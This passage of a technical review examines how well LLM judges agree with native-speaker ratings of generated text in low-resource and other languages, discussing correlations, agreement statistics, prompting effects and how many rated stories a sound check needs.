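Random error can more easily change the order of two scores when they are close together, so squeezing all the scores together can weaken a correlation, although it doesn't change the correlation by itself. Across the six writers, each additional point from the native speakers went with only about 0.12 of a point from the judges on language correctness, compared with 0.43 on grammar.

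This helps to explain the study's most striking disagreement. The native speakers scored YandexGPT 1.49 points above GPT-2 base on language correctness, while the judges put GPT-2 base ahead by 0.10. Since the judges' scores rose by only 0.12 of a point for each point in the human scores, they should have put YandexGPT ahead by about 0.17. But the judges' averages cover only 12 texts by YandexGPT and 30 by GPT-2 base. If the scores for single texts had a standard deviation of half a point, the gap between the averages would have a standard error of 0.17, and the two models would come out in the wrong order about one time in six. The judges more likely failed to detect a difference that was obvious to native speakers than preferred GPT-2's Bashkir.

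The overall correlation can be positive even when one pair is reversed. Across the six models, the judges' average scores and the native speakers' average scores correlate at 0.47. But the positive result depends entirely on GPT-2 medium, which both groups put last. Only 27 per cent of the tokens it produced counted as Bashkir, compared with 53 to 60 per cent for the other models, and most of its other tokens were English, which a judge could notice without knowing Bashkir. Without GPT-2 medium, the correlation is −0.27, although five points are far too few to show a real reversal.

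Arabov and Khaybullina also had the judges compare texts in pairs, which avoids numerical scales. About half of the comparisons involving the three larger models ended in a tie. Mistral won 18 comparisons and YandexGPT 16, and neither lost any. The native speakers clearly preferred YandexGPT on all three criteria. Arabov and Khaybullina suggest that the judges may have favoured longer texts, but they didn't test this, and a difference of two wins is too small to need much explanation.

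Choosing between texts produced a large difference between two small models that the native speakers had rated almost equally. DistilGPT2 won nine comparisons and lost four, while GPT-2 base won one and lost 23. Their average ratings over the three criteria were 1.75 and 1.68.

### Customer-service dialogues in three related languages

Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, looked for unreliable judging with a method that needs few human ratings. They had six models write customer-service dialogues in the related languages Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, and in English. They requested the same mix of industries, customer problems and dialogue lengths in every language. GPT-5 mini then scored 100 dialogues from each model in each language. They reasoned that if GPT-5 mini ranked the models differently in Finnish and Hungarian,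 the judging was probably at fault.

The models wrote different dialogues in each language, which weakens this inference. A model could actually be better than the others in Finnish and worse in Hungarian. Chung and Freienthal acknowledge that they can't completely rule this out.

The reported Kendall correlation for coherence is −0.06 between the Estonian and Hungarian rankings and −0.17 between the Finnish and Hungarian ones. Both values compare GPT-5 mini's rankings in one language with its own rankings in another. Nobody rated the Finnish or Hungarian dialogues by hand, so these values don't show whether the judge disagreed with people and can't be compared with GPT-4o's −0.6 on the English stories about Egypt.

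The negative values also conflict with the average coherence scores in the same paper:

| Writer model | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Command-R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

Unless the published averages are wrong, GPT-5 mini's coherence rankings of the six writers are nearly identical across the three languages, with Kendall correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude and Llama 70B lead in every language, so the correlation would still be 0.20 even if the order within the top three and within the bottom three were reversed. This contradicts the −0.17, as does an appendix to the paper, which describes the Finnish and Hungarian coherence rankings as stable. GPT-5 mini's fluency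 scores put the writers in the same order in all three languages.

Translating the judge's prompt into Estonian made little difference either. In Chung and Freienthal's test, the judge's scores for the Estonian dialogues changed by less than 0.05.

Three native speakers rated 100 of the Estonian dialogues. They found the content sensible in 84 per cent of them and gave fluency an average score of 2.11 on a scale from 0 to 3. GPT-5 mini, the LLM judge, gave the six writers average fluency scores between 1.04 and 2.35, with a mean of 1.64. If the human sample drew evenly on the six writers and the two scales were equivalent, the judge was about half a point stricter. Chung and Freienthal say that the judge's scores align imperfectly with the human ones, but they report no correlation between the two, so it is unclear how well the judge ranked the dialogues.

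The annotators' comments suggest that a judge would have to notice unnatural phrasing that could pass an ordinary grammar check. In one dialogue, an agent introduces himself as "Harald siin", a literal translation of "Harald here". An Estonian would more likely say "Mina olen Harald" ("I am Harald"). In another, the customer uses *kuid*, a word for "but" used mainly in writing. The annotators gave both dialogues full marks for coherence but only 1 out of 3 for fluency, and described the language in such dialogues as that of a good foreign learner.

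GPT-5 mini's scores also suggest that the quality of models' writing varies more in smaller languages. Its average fluency scores for the same six writers spanned only 0.06 points in English, from 2.94 to 3.00, but 1.31 points in Estonian. Differences that large make the judge's task easier, as with the Arabic stories about Egypt.

### Whether native speakers agree

The Estonian annotators' agreement had a kappa of 0.385 for coherence and 0.321 for fluency. The coherence kappa looks low partly because the answers were skewed, which lowers kappa. If each annotator called about 84 per cent of the dialogues sensible, a kappa of 0.385 means they agreed on about 84 per cent of them, which is respectable for a yes/no question.

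Human raters of Javanese and Sundanese stories agreed well, and their scores varied more. These local languages of Indonesia have about 80 million and 32 million speakers, but little labelled text. Pranida, Genadi and Koto (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages*, had two native speakers of each language rate five-sentence stories written by six models. The two raters' scores for coherence and fluency correlated at 0.6 to 0.7. A perfect judge's scores would correlate with the average of two such raters at about 0.87 to 0.91.

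The Egyptian raters' fluency scores for English stories of the same length had a correlation of 0.0. Raters can therefore be reliable in a low-resource language and unreliable in English. Part of the contrast comes from the wide range of quality among the Sundanese stories, since GPT-4o's averaged 4.2 out of 5 for fluency and Mixtral's averaged 1.5.

Cultural relevance, a yes/no question in this study, was harder to judge. Kappa was between 0.4 and 0.6 on this question and on whether the story was correct. Only 66 per cent of the human-written Javanese stories were culturally relevant according to both raters, although native speakers had written them on topics such as weddings, food and traditional games. For GPT-4o's stories, the figure was 68 per cent. A judge that accepted every human-written Javanese story would have disagreed with at least one rater on about a third of them.

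Pranida and colleagues trained XLM-R, a multilingual model much smaller than an LLM, to separate good stories from bad ones, and did not use an LLM judge. They used 600 stories that people had rated, and the model was right 68 per cent of the time on stories held back from training. They then used it to filter 12,000 generated stories and kept 1,220. With an error rate of about a third, the filter must have kept some bad stories and discarded some good ones, but that rate is not surprising for a model trained on so few examples.

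### Transcripts in Akan and Amharic

The highest correlations for low-resource languages in these studies come from a narrower task, judging how well a transcript keeps the speaker's meaning. In *WAXAL*, Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on recordings in 19 African languages. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs of transcripts, one correct and one machine-made, and had it score from 0 to 1 how much of the meaning survived. Native speakers scored a sample of the same pairs in Akan, spoken in Ghana, and Amharic, spoken in Ethiopia.

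| Language | Pairs | Judge–human r | 95 per cent interval | Average error | Score bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akan | 50 | 0.74 | 0.58 to 0.84 | 0.13 | +0.01 |
| Amharic | 49 | 0.68 | 0.49 to 0.81 | 0.14 | +0.05 |

Gemini's errors were too small for it to have compressed the scale badly or scored much too high. It also seems to have understood some of the grammar. In one Akan example, the machine transcript had almost every word right but made a plural subject singular. Gemini identified the change and gave the transcript 0.85.

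Comparing two transcripts is easier than judging a story. The judge has the correct text, which records what an Akan speaker said, so it can find most errors by looking for words that differ. To judge a story's fluency, it must rely on its own knowledge of the language to decide whether a speaker would phrase a sentence that way.

A simple count of wrong words might therefore also have correlated fairly well with the native speakers' scores. Testing that count on the same 99 pairs would show how much Gemini's knowledge of the languages contributed. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also far more capable than the three models that judged the Bashkir texts, so the higher correlations may come from the better judge as well as the easier task.

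### Lessons that native speakers scored higher

In the Bashkir study, the judges scored weak text too high and good text too low. Belay and colleagues found a more consistent bias in a newer judge, GPT-5.2. They built AI tutors for English speakers learning one of ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Yorùbá and Zulu. The judge and native speakers scored 100 tutoring samples in each language on how well they followed the request, how complete they were as lessons, how accurate the language and cultural information was, and how natural they sounded.

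The native speakers gave higher average scores than GPT-5.2 in most cases. The gap was largest for completeness and for linguistic and cultural accuracy, and smaller for naturalness. Belay and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 may underestimate teaching quality and miss nuances of language and culture.

A weak command of the African languages can't fully explain the gap. Completeness was one of the two criteria with the largest gap, yet the tutors explain everything in English, and a judge can tell whether a lesson has an explanation, examples and an exercise without knowing any Yorùbá. The scale may have contributed. The judge could give only 1, 3, 5 or 7, and a 7 for completeness required a clear explanation, several relevant examples and a practice exercise or guidance towards the next level. A judge that applied this strictly would often have had to give a 5. The native speakers may also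 have been lenient.

Belay and colleagues present these averages as a measure of agreement but report no correlation, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.2 ranked the lessons in the same order as the native speakers.

### The missing negative correlation

A limited search found no study that reports a negative judge–human correlation on text in a low-resource language. The correlations it found were often weak. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), four judges scored translations involving African languages, and their correlations with human scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.46. The prompt mattered about as much as the judge. Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere, reached 0.40 with one prompt and 0.22 with another. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* lists agreement as low as a kappa of 0.03, for GPT-4o's quality ratings in one study.

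Some negative numbers in this literature are easy to mistake for reversed correlations. *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* (2025) found that judges were weaker in low-resource languages on parallel texts. Several negative entries in one of its tables are differences between two ways of prompting the judge. Haldar and colleagues found negative alphas for fluency in English summaries, and these resulted from differences in score level.

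Joshi and colleagues put Persian and Polish in class 4, just below English, so neither counts as low-resource under the usual cutoff. GPT-4o's apparent reversal on human-written Persian texts and the weak negative correlation for Polish coherence are therefore not evidence about low-resource languages.

The lack of reported reversals is not strong evidence that they never happen. Few researchers collect human ratings in these languages, and the Estonian and tutoring studies collected them but did not report a correlation. Researchers who find that their judge disagrees with native speakers may also replace the judge without publishing the result.

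However, reversals may be less common in these languages for now. A difference in taste can reverse a correlation only if the texts are otherwise similar in quality, and some current models still write Bashkir, Estonian and Sundanese much better than others. As the weaker models improve, these differences will shrink, and the judge–human correlation could fall or even turn negative while the judges' knowledge of the languages improves.

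## The same texts judged in different languages

The quality of model-written text varies more in some languages than in others, which makes a judge's correlations hard to compare across languages. Parallel texts, the same items translated into several languages, largely remove this problem. If a wrong answer in English is equally wrong when translated into Telugu, quality varies by the same amount in both languages, and a lower correlation in Telugu must come from the judge or the translation.

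The method requires actual translations, not just matched requests like those of Chung and Freienthal.

Translation preserves content better than fluency. A translator can carry over a factual mistake or a plot hole, but a wrong verb ending in English has no exact counterpart in Arabic, and a good translator may unintentionally smooth out a clumsy sentence. So parallel texts can't directly test the fluency scores that produced the −0.6 correlation for English stories about Egypt.

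### Answers written to a target score

In *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators*, Chang, Gao and colleagues had ten LLM judges score 500 answers in each of seven languages on a scale of 1 to 5. The answers came from RECON, a test set that Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs*. To create each answer, the RECON team gave GPT-4o a question and a rubric and told it to write an answer that deserved a particular score, then checked that the answer matched that score. The five scores were equally common. GPT-4o translated the answers into Bengali, French, German, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu, and people corrected the translations, taking care not to fix the mistakes in low-scoring answers.

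The scores that Chang and colleagues call human judgments are the scores the answers were written to deserve. Nobody read the answers and rated them freely, so the correlation measures how well a judge recovers the intended score. This works across languages only if an answer written to deserve a 3 in English still deserves a 3 in Telugu. If translation made some answers better or worse, even a perfect judge of Telugu would disagree with the scores carried over from English.

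Translation errors could explain small drops in the correlation but probably not the largest. The correlation for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, was 0.772 in English and 0.674 in Telugu. By the attenuation formula, translation alone could cause that drop only if it accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the quality of the Telugu answers. Translation would typically have to shift an answer's quality by 0.8 points on the five-point scale, and the people correcting the translations should have caught most shifts that large.

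### Ten judges in seven languages

The table shows Pearson correlations for five of the judges and the average over all ten. The models are now old.

| Judge | English | German | French | Urdu | Hindi | Bengali | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.772 | 0.762 | 0.756 | 0.746 | 0.747 | 0.738 | 0.674 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.752 | 0.762 | 0.747 | 0.747 | 0.741 | 0.730 | 0.704 |
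| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.757 | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.713 | 0.695 | 0.656 | 0.649 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.713 | 0.672 | 0.654 | 0.676 | 0.636 | 0.568 | 0.487 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.503 | 0.491 | 0.516 | 0.441 | 0.418 | 0.331 | 0.320 |
| Average of ten | 0.663 | 0.650 | 0.645 | 0.622 | 0.600 | 0.582 | 0.521 |

Agreement was weaker in the languages with less training data, but all 70 correlations were positive. Even the lowest, 0.320 for Llama 3.1 8B in Telugu, has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.24 to 0.40. The choice of judge mattered more than the language. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a higher correlation in Telugu than Llama 3.1 8B had in any language.

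The label "low-resource" is loose here too. Chang and colleagues apply it to Hindi, which Doddapaneni and colleagues call high-resource.

Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same family. Chang and colleagues report that the advantage was not significant for Llama in Telugu (p = 0.482), but the correlations were 0.487 and 0.320 over 500 items, and a gap that large should be clearly significant.

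The even spread of intended scores makes all these correlations higher than they would be if the texts were closer to one another in quality. By Thorndike's formula for range restriction, if the answers had varied only a quarter as much, Gemini's correlation would have been about 0.29 in English and 0.22 in Telugu. The narrower range would have lowered its correlation far more than the change from English to Telugu did.

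Newer judges may have a smaller gap between languages. In *M-GATE*, the average score of three LLM judges correlated with the average of three human raters at 0.80 in high-resource languages, 0.77 in the middle group and 0.78 in low-resource ones. Averaging raised these values from about 0.65, the typical correlation between a single judge and a single person. The test covered only 300 items, so it could have missed a modest gap.

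### Native speakers' ratings

Doddapaneni and colleagues also collected free ratings from three native speakers of each of four languages, who scored answers that small models had written to 100 of the questions. GPT-4o's correlation with their average was 0.67 in Urdu, 0.62 in Telugu, 0.61 in Hindi and only 0.37 in Bengali. This order differs from the one for the intended scores, where GPT-4o's weighted kappa was slightly lower in Telugu and identical in the other three languages.

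The raters' reported agreement was the same in Bengali and Hindi, so noisier ratings probably don't explain the low Bengali figure. The small models' Bengali answers may instead have been closer to one another in quality. Parallel texts rule out that kind of difference between languages, but a team using a judge on real output will face it.

### Planted errors

Another way to test a judge is to damage a text in a known way and see how much the judge lowers its score. Chang and colleagues did this with titles and summaries, using GPT-4o to introduce six kinds of damage into each, such as reversing the meaning or repeating a phrase. People checked the results. The table shows how many points Gemini 1.5 Pro deducted on average.

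| Damage | English | German | Hindi | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title: meaning reversed | 3.05 | 2.07 | 2.03 | 2.00 |
| Title: average of all six kinds | 1.25 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Summary: repetition | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Summary: sentences swapped | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Summary: average of all six kinds | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

Gemini reacted most strongly in English, as did most of the other judges. A shortage of training data doesn't explain the rest of the order. German has far more training text than Telugu, yet of the seven languages, Gemini reacted least to damaged summaries in German. GPT-3.5 Turbo reacted most to damaged titles in Urdu, deducting 1.20 points on average, compared with 0.79 in English.

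Chang and colleagues observe that a judge's correlation with the intended scores tends to be highest in the language where the judge is most sensitive to damaged summaries. For Gemini, English ranks first on both measures, but the order of the other languages differs. Across all seven languages, the two measures are only weakly related (r = 0.28).

A small drop in score is not necessarily a mistake, because nobody rated the damaged texts and the right size of drop is unknown. One of the supposed fluency errors was a change to the passive voice, which is grammatical. Gemini may also have scored some undamaged Telugu texts lower, leaving less room for the score to fall.

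Swapping sentences is the most relevant damage for stories, since a story told out of order is less coherent. Gemini deducted only 0.30 points for this, even in English. But swapping two sentences may harm a news summary less than a story, so the result can't be applied directly to stories.

### Reference answers

Giving the judge a reference answer to compare with lowered its correlation with human ratings in 60 of the 70 combinations of judge and language that Chang and colleagues tested. Gemini's correlation in Telugu fell from 0.674 to 0.474, while its correlation in English hardly changed. The correlation for GLM-4-Flash, a smaller model, fell by 0.376 even in English. Qwen2.5 72B was the main exception, and its correlation rose slightly in six of the seven languages. No correlation became negative, though the lowest was only about 0.04.

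Doddapaneni and colleagues found the opposite with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained as a judge. Its weighted kappa in Telugu was 0.69 with an English reference answer, compared with 0.63 for a version trained without one. Their judge was trained to use references and wrote feedback before scoring, whereas Chang and colleagues told theirs to give only a number. Either difference could explain why the results differ.

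References also helped a little in judging translations. *SSA-COMET* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM judges on news translated into ten African languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.625 when it had a professional translation to compare against and 0.603 when it didn't. A translation has far fewer acceptable versions than a story, so a reference is less likely to mislead the judge.

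### Training a judge in one language

A lack of Telugu data may not fully explain weak judging in Telugu. Chang and colleagues trained two small judges on 70 per cent of the RECON items in one language at a time, then tested them on the remaining items in all seven languages. Llama 3.1 8B's correlation in Telugu rose from 0.308 to 0.374 after training on Telugu, to 0.523 after training on English, and to 0.665 after training on Bengali.

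Llama probably learned what each score should look like and could then apply that in any language. Only about 150 items per language were left for testing, so small differences between the trained versions mean little, but the gap between 0.374 and 0.665 is too large to ignore.

The language of the training data mattered more when the training set was much larger. Doddapaneni and colleagues trained versions of the same model on 100,000 examples each. In Telugu, the version trained on Telugu reached a weighted kappa of 0.69, compared with 0.56 to 0.62 for the other non-English versions and 0.50 for the English one. In Hindi, the English version reached only 0.08. A few hundred examples may be enough to teach a judge the scale, but learning to judge a particular language well takes far more.

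### The same judge compared with itself

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, examined whether a judge gives the same verdict on the same content in every language. They tested five models on question answering, maths, translation, summaries and dialogue in a total of 25 languages. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which can measure agreement among more than two raters, treating each language's verdicts as a separate rater. A judge that gives the same wrong verdicts in every language gets a kappa of 1, so the measure doesn't show whether the judge agrees with people.

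Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3, but the values in their main table average 0.24 for yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. They found lower consistency in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it.

The low kappas exaggerate the inconsistency, however. Every answer the judges saw was a correct one from the original dataset, so their verdicts were skewed, which lowers kappa. The last column below gives the share of items on which the verdicts in two languages agreed, calculated from the published figures.

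| Judge and task | Answers judged correct | Fleiss' kappa | Agreement between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, question answering | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, question answering | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

GPT-4o has the highest kappa where its verdicts differed most between languages. Raw agreement has the opposite weakness, because a judge that always gives the verdict "correct" gets 100 per cent. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both.

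Fu and Liu proposed a majority vote among three open models as a remedy. The vote was usually more consistent than the least consistent of the three, but it beat the most consistent one in only two of ten comparisons, so a team that can identify the most consistent model gains little from voting.

A follow-up by the same two researchers and a colleague, *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026), gave judges wrong answers as well as right ones, in equal numbers, to multiple-choice questions in 23 languages. GPT-6.1, a recent OpenAI model, reached a kappa of 0.95 and was right about 96 per cent of the time. Jev, a cheaper model that outputs probabilities instead of text, reached a kappa of 0.81. Its verdicts in Yorùbá matched its English ones only 77.5 per cent of the time, mostly because it accepted wrong answers that it had rejected in English. Its verdicts in Albanian,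 which the dataset also classes as low-resource, matched 96.8 per cent of the time.

On a different task, GPT-6.1 had a Spearman correlation of only 0.30 with human ratings of response quality in 47 language varieties. A judge can therefore be almost perfectly consistent about facts and still agree only weakly with people about quality. The two results come from different texts, so they don't show that GPT-6.1 misjudged quality in the same way in every language.

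Judges can also rank texts equally well in two languages but use different parts of the scale. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), average scores for identical content differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. Hindi and Hebrew versions scored highest, and Italian, French and Spanish ones were among the lowest. This bias would matter to anyone comparing average scores across languages, for example to decide whether a model writes better stories in Hindi or in Italian.

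### Changing the prompt

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, an October 2026 study, compared nine ways of prompting four open models in 27 languages. Outside English, only translations into African languages had human ratings. The table gives the Spearman correlations with those ratings for four of the methods.

| Prompt | Aya 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
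| Judge told it is a professional translator | 0.404 | 0.423 | 0.415 | 0.366 |
| Instructions in English, with a note on the text's language | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.335 |
| Instructions in the text's language | 0.219 | 0.455 | 0.414 | 0.356 |
| Translate into English, then score | 0.244 | 0.331 | 0.266 | 0.250 |

Writing the instructions in the text's language gave Gemma its best result and Aya its worst. It also raised Gemma's average score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya's by 0.32. In Yorùbá, Aya's average fell by 2.16 points on a five-point scale. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated instructions, so faulty wording may have caused part of the change. Translating the text into English first worked poorly for every judge, perhaps because judges correct errors as they translate.

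The ratings come from the dataset that Li and colleagues built. They gave their judges five translations with human scores as examples, and Gemma 3 27B's correlation averaged 0.453, about the same as its best result in the October study. Gemini 2.5 Pro's much higher average of 0.625 is therefore probably due more to its being a better judge than to a better prompt. Telling the judges to mark errors before scoring lowered the average correlation for all eight models, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.506 to 0.335.

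Gemini agreed more with human scores in languages where people agreed more with each other. Two native speakers of each language had rated 300 of the same translations. The Spearman correlation between the two speakers was 0.72 for Luo and 0.48 for Hausa. Between Gemini and the human scores, it was 0.78 for Luo and 0.47 for Hausa. Across all ten languages, the human and Gemini correlations were themselves correlated (r = 0.86). Luo has less training text than Hausa, so the amount of training text doesn't explain why Luo's correlations were higher. The Luo translations may have varied more in quality.

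### Having a judge reconsider

Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, used inconsistency between languages as a prompt for a second look. Their June study tested the method on questions with one right answer. It works as follows:

1. The judge translates the question and the proposed answer into several other languages.
2. It assesses each version separately, giving a verdict of correct or incorrect and a short reason.
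3. A program calculates the share of pairs of versions that received the same verdict.
4. If the share is below 0.8, the program adds the verdicts and reasons to the prompt and the judge assesses the item again, for up to three rounds.

With four versions, a single dissenting verdict lowers the share to 0.5, so the judge in effect has to be unanimous to stop early.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B on four of the tasks.

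| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 58.6% | 63.4% | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| What a pronoun refers to | 67.0% | 72.9% | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Story endings | 74.5% | 78.8% | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Reading comprehension | 62.5% | 63.9% | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The method also helped much stronger judges. On story endings, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 92.5 to 95.2 per cent and GPT-4.1's from 94.6 to 96.9 per cent. A plain majority vote across languages helped Qwen much less and lowered its accuracy on cause and effect to 49 per cent, about the same as guessing. The reasons evidently matter, because an argument in one version may persuade the judge to overturn the others.

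Accuracy and consistency did not always improve together. On cause and effect, accuracy peaked after three rounds of discussion, while the judge's consistency with itself kept rising through the fifth.

The kappas are harder to interpret than the gains in accuracy. Fu and Lu say that right and wrong answers were equally common among the items. If GPT-4.1 was right 94.6 per cent of the time, its verdicts in two languages could differ on at most 10.8 per cent of items on average, which would put kappa at about 0.78 or higher. The reported value is 0.29. A value that low would make sense if Fu and Lu calculated kappa from whether each verdict was right, instead of from the verdicts themselves, since nearly all the verdicts were right.

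### Whether the remedies work on stories

None of these studies tested its remedy against human ratings of generated stories. RECON includes some creative writing, but its correlations combine this with reasoning and factual questions. Chang and colleagues took their titles and summaries from a collection that also has a story-writing task, but they did not use that task.

The story endings in Fu and Lu's study come closest to judging stories. The judge reads the start of a short story and decides whether a proposed ending is the right one. This tests whether it can follow a plot in Swahili or Burmese, which it needs to do to score coherence. But each ending is either right or wrong, so the task doesn't test whether a judge can tell a good story from a slightly better one, or whether its preferences in prose match a reader's.

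A direct test could be to translate the English stories about Egypt into Arabic and have the same raters and GPT-4o score the cultural relevance of both versions. GPT-4o's correlation with the raters was 0.4 for the original English stories and 0.9 for a separate set in Arabic. If the correlation stayed near 0.4 for the translations, the stories themselves would probably explain the difference between the two sets, whereas a rise to 0.9 would suggest that the language explains it.

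## How studies check their judges, and what a sound check needs

A judge's agreement with people depends on the language, the criterion and the set of stories, so researchers have to measure it again in each new setting. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* examines how often they do. Its team searched titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers, as of November 2025. They found 650 papers that mentioned LLM judges, of which 49 also used a term such as "multilingual" or "low-resource". In 33 of those 49, a model judged text that another model or a person had produced. The search would have missed a paper on Yorùbá stories that used none of these terms.

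Judges from OpenAI's GPT family appeared in 26 of the 33 papers, and 15 papers relied on a single family of models. Twenty-three papers compared the judge with human ratings or known correct labels in at least one language. Two tested only whether the judge was consistent with itself. In one, GPT-4 ranked the same answers five times, and a top-ranked answer kept its rank in all five runs only 8.4 per cent of the time. The remaining eight papers reported no check of the judge.

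### How a check in English comes to cover other languages

The survey's examples show how this happens. GPT-4 agreed with people about 85 per cent of the time on MT-Bench, an English test of chatbot answers. Boughorbel and Hawasly translated the test into Arabic in 2023, used GPT-4 as the judge again, and cited the English figure as evidence that the judge was reliable. A year later, Boughorbel and other colleagues had GPT-4 score short stories that small models had written in Arabic. They said it sometimes struggled to assess consistency, grammar and creativity, but they did not compare its scores with human ratings.

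GPT-4 may still have judged those stories well. GPT-4o later reached correlations of 0.9 on the Arabic stories about Egypt, but it was a newer model scoring different stories, so that result doesn't show that the earlier scores were accurate.

Mendonca and colleagues built a judge of dialogue coherence for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, where ratings already existed. A study of Nepali text cited GPT-4o's general ability in many languages instead of testing its scores. A study of Yorùbá answers used three judges from different companies but no human ratings of the answers. The three models could agree simply because they all lack the same knowledge.

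In the survey's table, at least 13 of the 23 papers with a check covered every language they judged, while two checked only English, two checked some of their languages, and one didn't specify. These counts support a milder claim than the survey's conclusion that researchers still validate judges mostly in English. The bigger problem is that eight papers had no check, and three of those judged low-resource languages.

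### Two early warnings

*Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that judges need checking in each language. It compared GPT-4 with three native speakers per text in nine languages. GPT-4 gave most texts the top score of 2, even when the raters disagreed. The raters disagreed on 26 per cent of the Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese texts, and GPT-4 almost never gave those texts a 0 or a 1.

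In a study by Hada and colleagues, GPT-4's overall agreement with people was high, but that means little because most of the texts were good. To test GPT-4 on worse writing, they shuffled a tenth of the words in each text. For one of the three writing tasks, this never lowered GPT-4's scores for Chinese or Japanese. None of the study's nine languages counts as low-resource under the usual cutoff.

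*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) uses 90,000 human judgments of answers by 30 models in ten Indian languages. The raters and GPT-4 compared answers in pairs and also scored them one at a time. Half the questions were about local culture, such as why a Telugu bride's parents pay for the birth of her first child, and the rest were about health and finance. The table gives Fleiss' kappa.

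| Questions | Pairs: people with each other | Pairs: GPT-4 with people | Scores: people with each other | Scores: GPT-4 with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

When scoring single answers, people agreed with each other almost as well on the cultural questions as on the others, but GPT-4's agreement with them fell from 0.37 to 0.24. Disagreement among the raters therefore can't explain the drop. GPT-4 even had an advantage, because Watts and colleagues compared it with the combined verdict of three raters.

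When people had marked both answers as containing invented facts, GPT-4 still chose one as better 87 per cent of the time, while people did so 53 per cent of the time.

### The survey's recommendations

The survey makes four recommendations:

1. Test the judge in every language in which it will be used.
2. Keep collecting some human ratings, and describe the people who gave them.
3. Check whether an older automatic measure would work as well.
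4. Consider cultural knowledge and the risks of the application separately from skill in the language.

A checklist turns these into questions for authors and reviewers about whether a study used more than one judge, calculated confidence intervals for each language, and documented the raters' language skills, expertise, pay and conflicts of interest. Tonga and colleagues would do well on the questions about raters, since they set strict requirements and collected ratings in every language, but badly on the others, because they used one judge and gave no intervals.

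The checklist has no target for the number of texts or raters, and no question about how much the texts vary in quality. A study could therefore satisfy it and still produce a correlation that is impossible to interpret.

### How many stories

Suppose a team wants to use a judge for short stories in Yorùbá. The number of stories that people rate determines how precisely the team can measure the judge–human correlation. These are 95 per cent intervals from Fisher's formula:

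| Stories | Interval if r = 0.5 | Interval if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.13 to 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| 400 | 0.42 to 0.57 | 0.76 to 0.83 |

Fifty stories are enough to show that the judge is better than guessing, but a correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with both a poor judge and a fairly good one. Using 200 stories halves the width of the confidence interval to 0.21, and using 400 narrows it only to 0.15.

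Comparing languages takes more stories. If the true correlation is 0.5 in English and 0.3 in Yorùbá, a study needs about 275 stories in each language for an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Many claims that a judge is worse in one language than another are based on far fewer.

A check can also have many cases overall but few in each language. *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures* (2026) reports that people confirmed a judge's verdict in 104 of 117 cases (88.9 per cent) across seven languages, including Igbo, Yorùbá and Kyrgyz. An even split would give about 17 cases per language. If people confirmed 15 of 17 in Yorùbá, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that language would be about 66 to 97 per cent. The raters also saw the judge's verdict before deciding whether it was right, which may have made them more likely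 to agree. In a sound check, raters score the stories without seeing the judge's scores.

### Which stories

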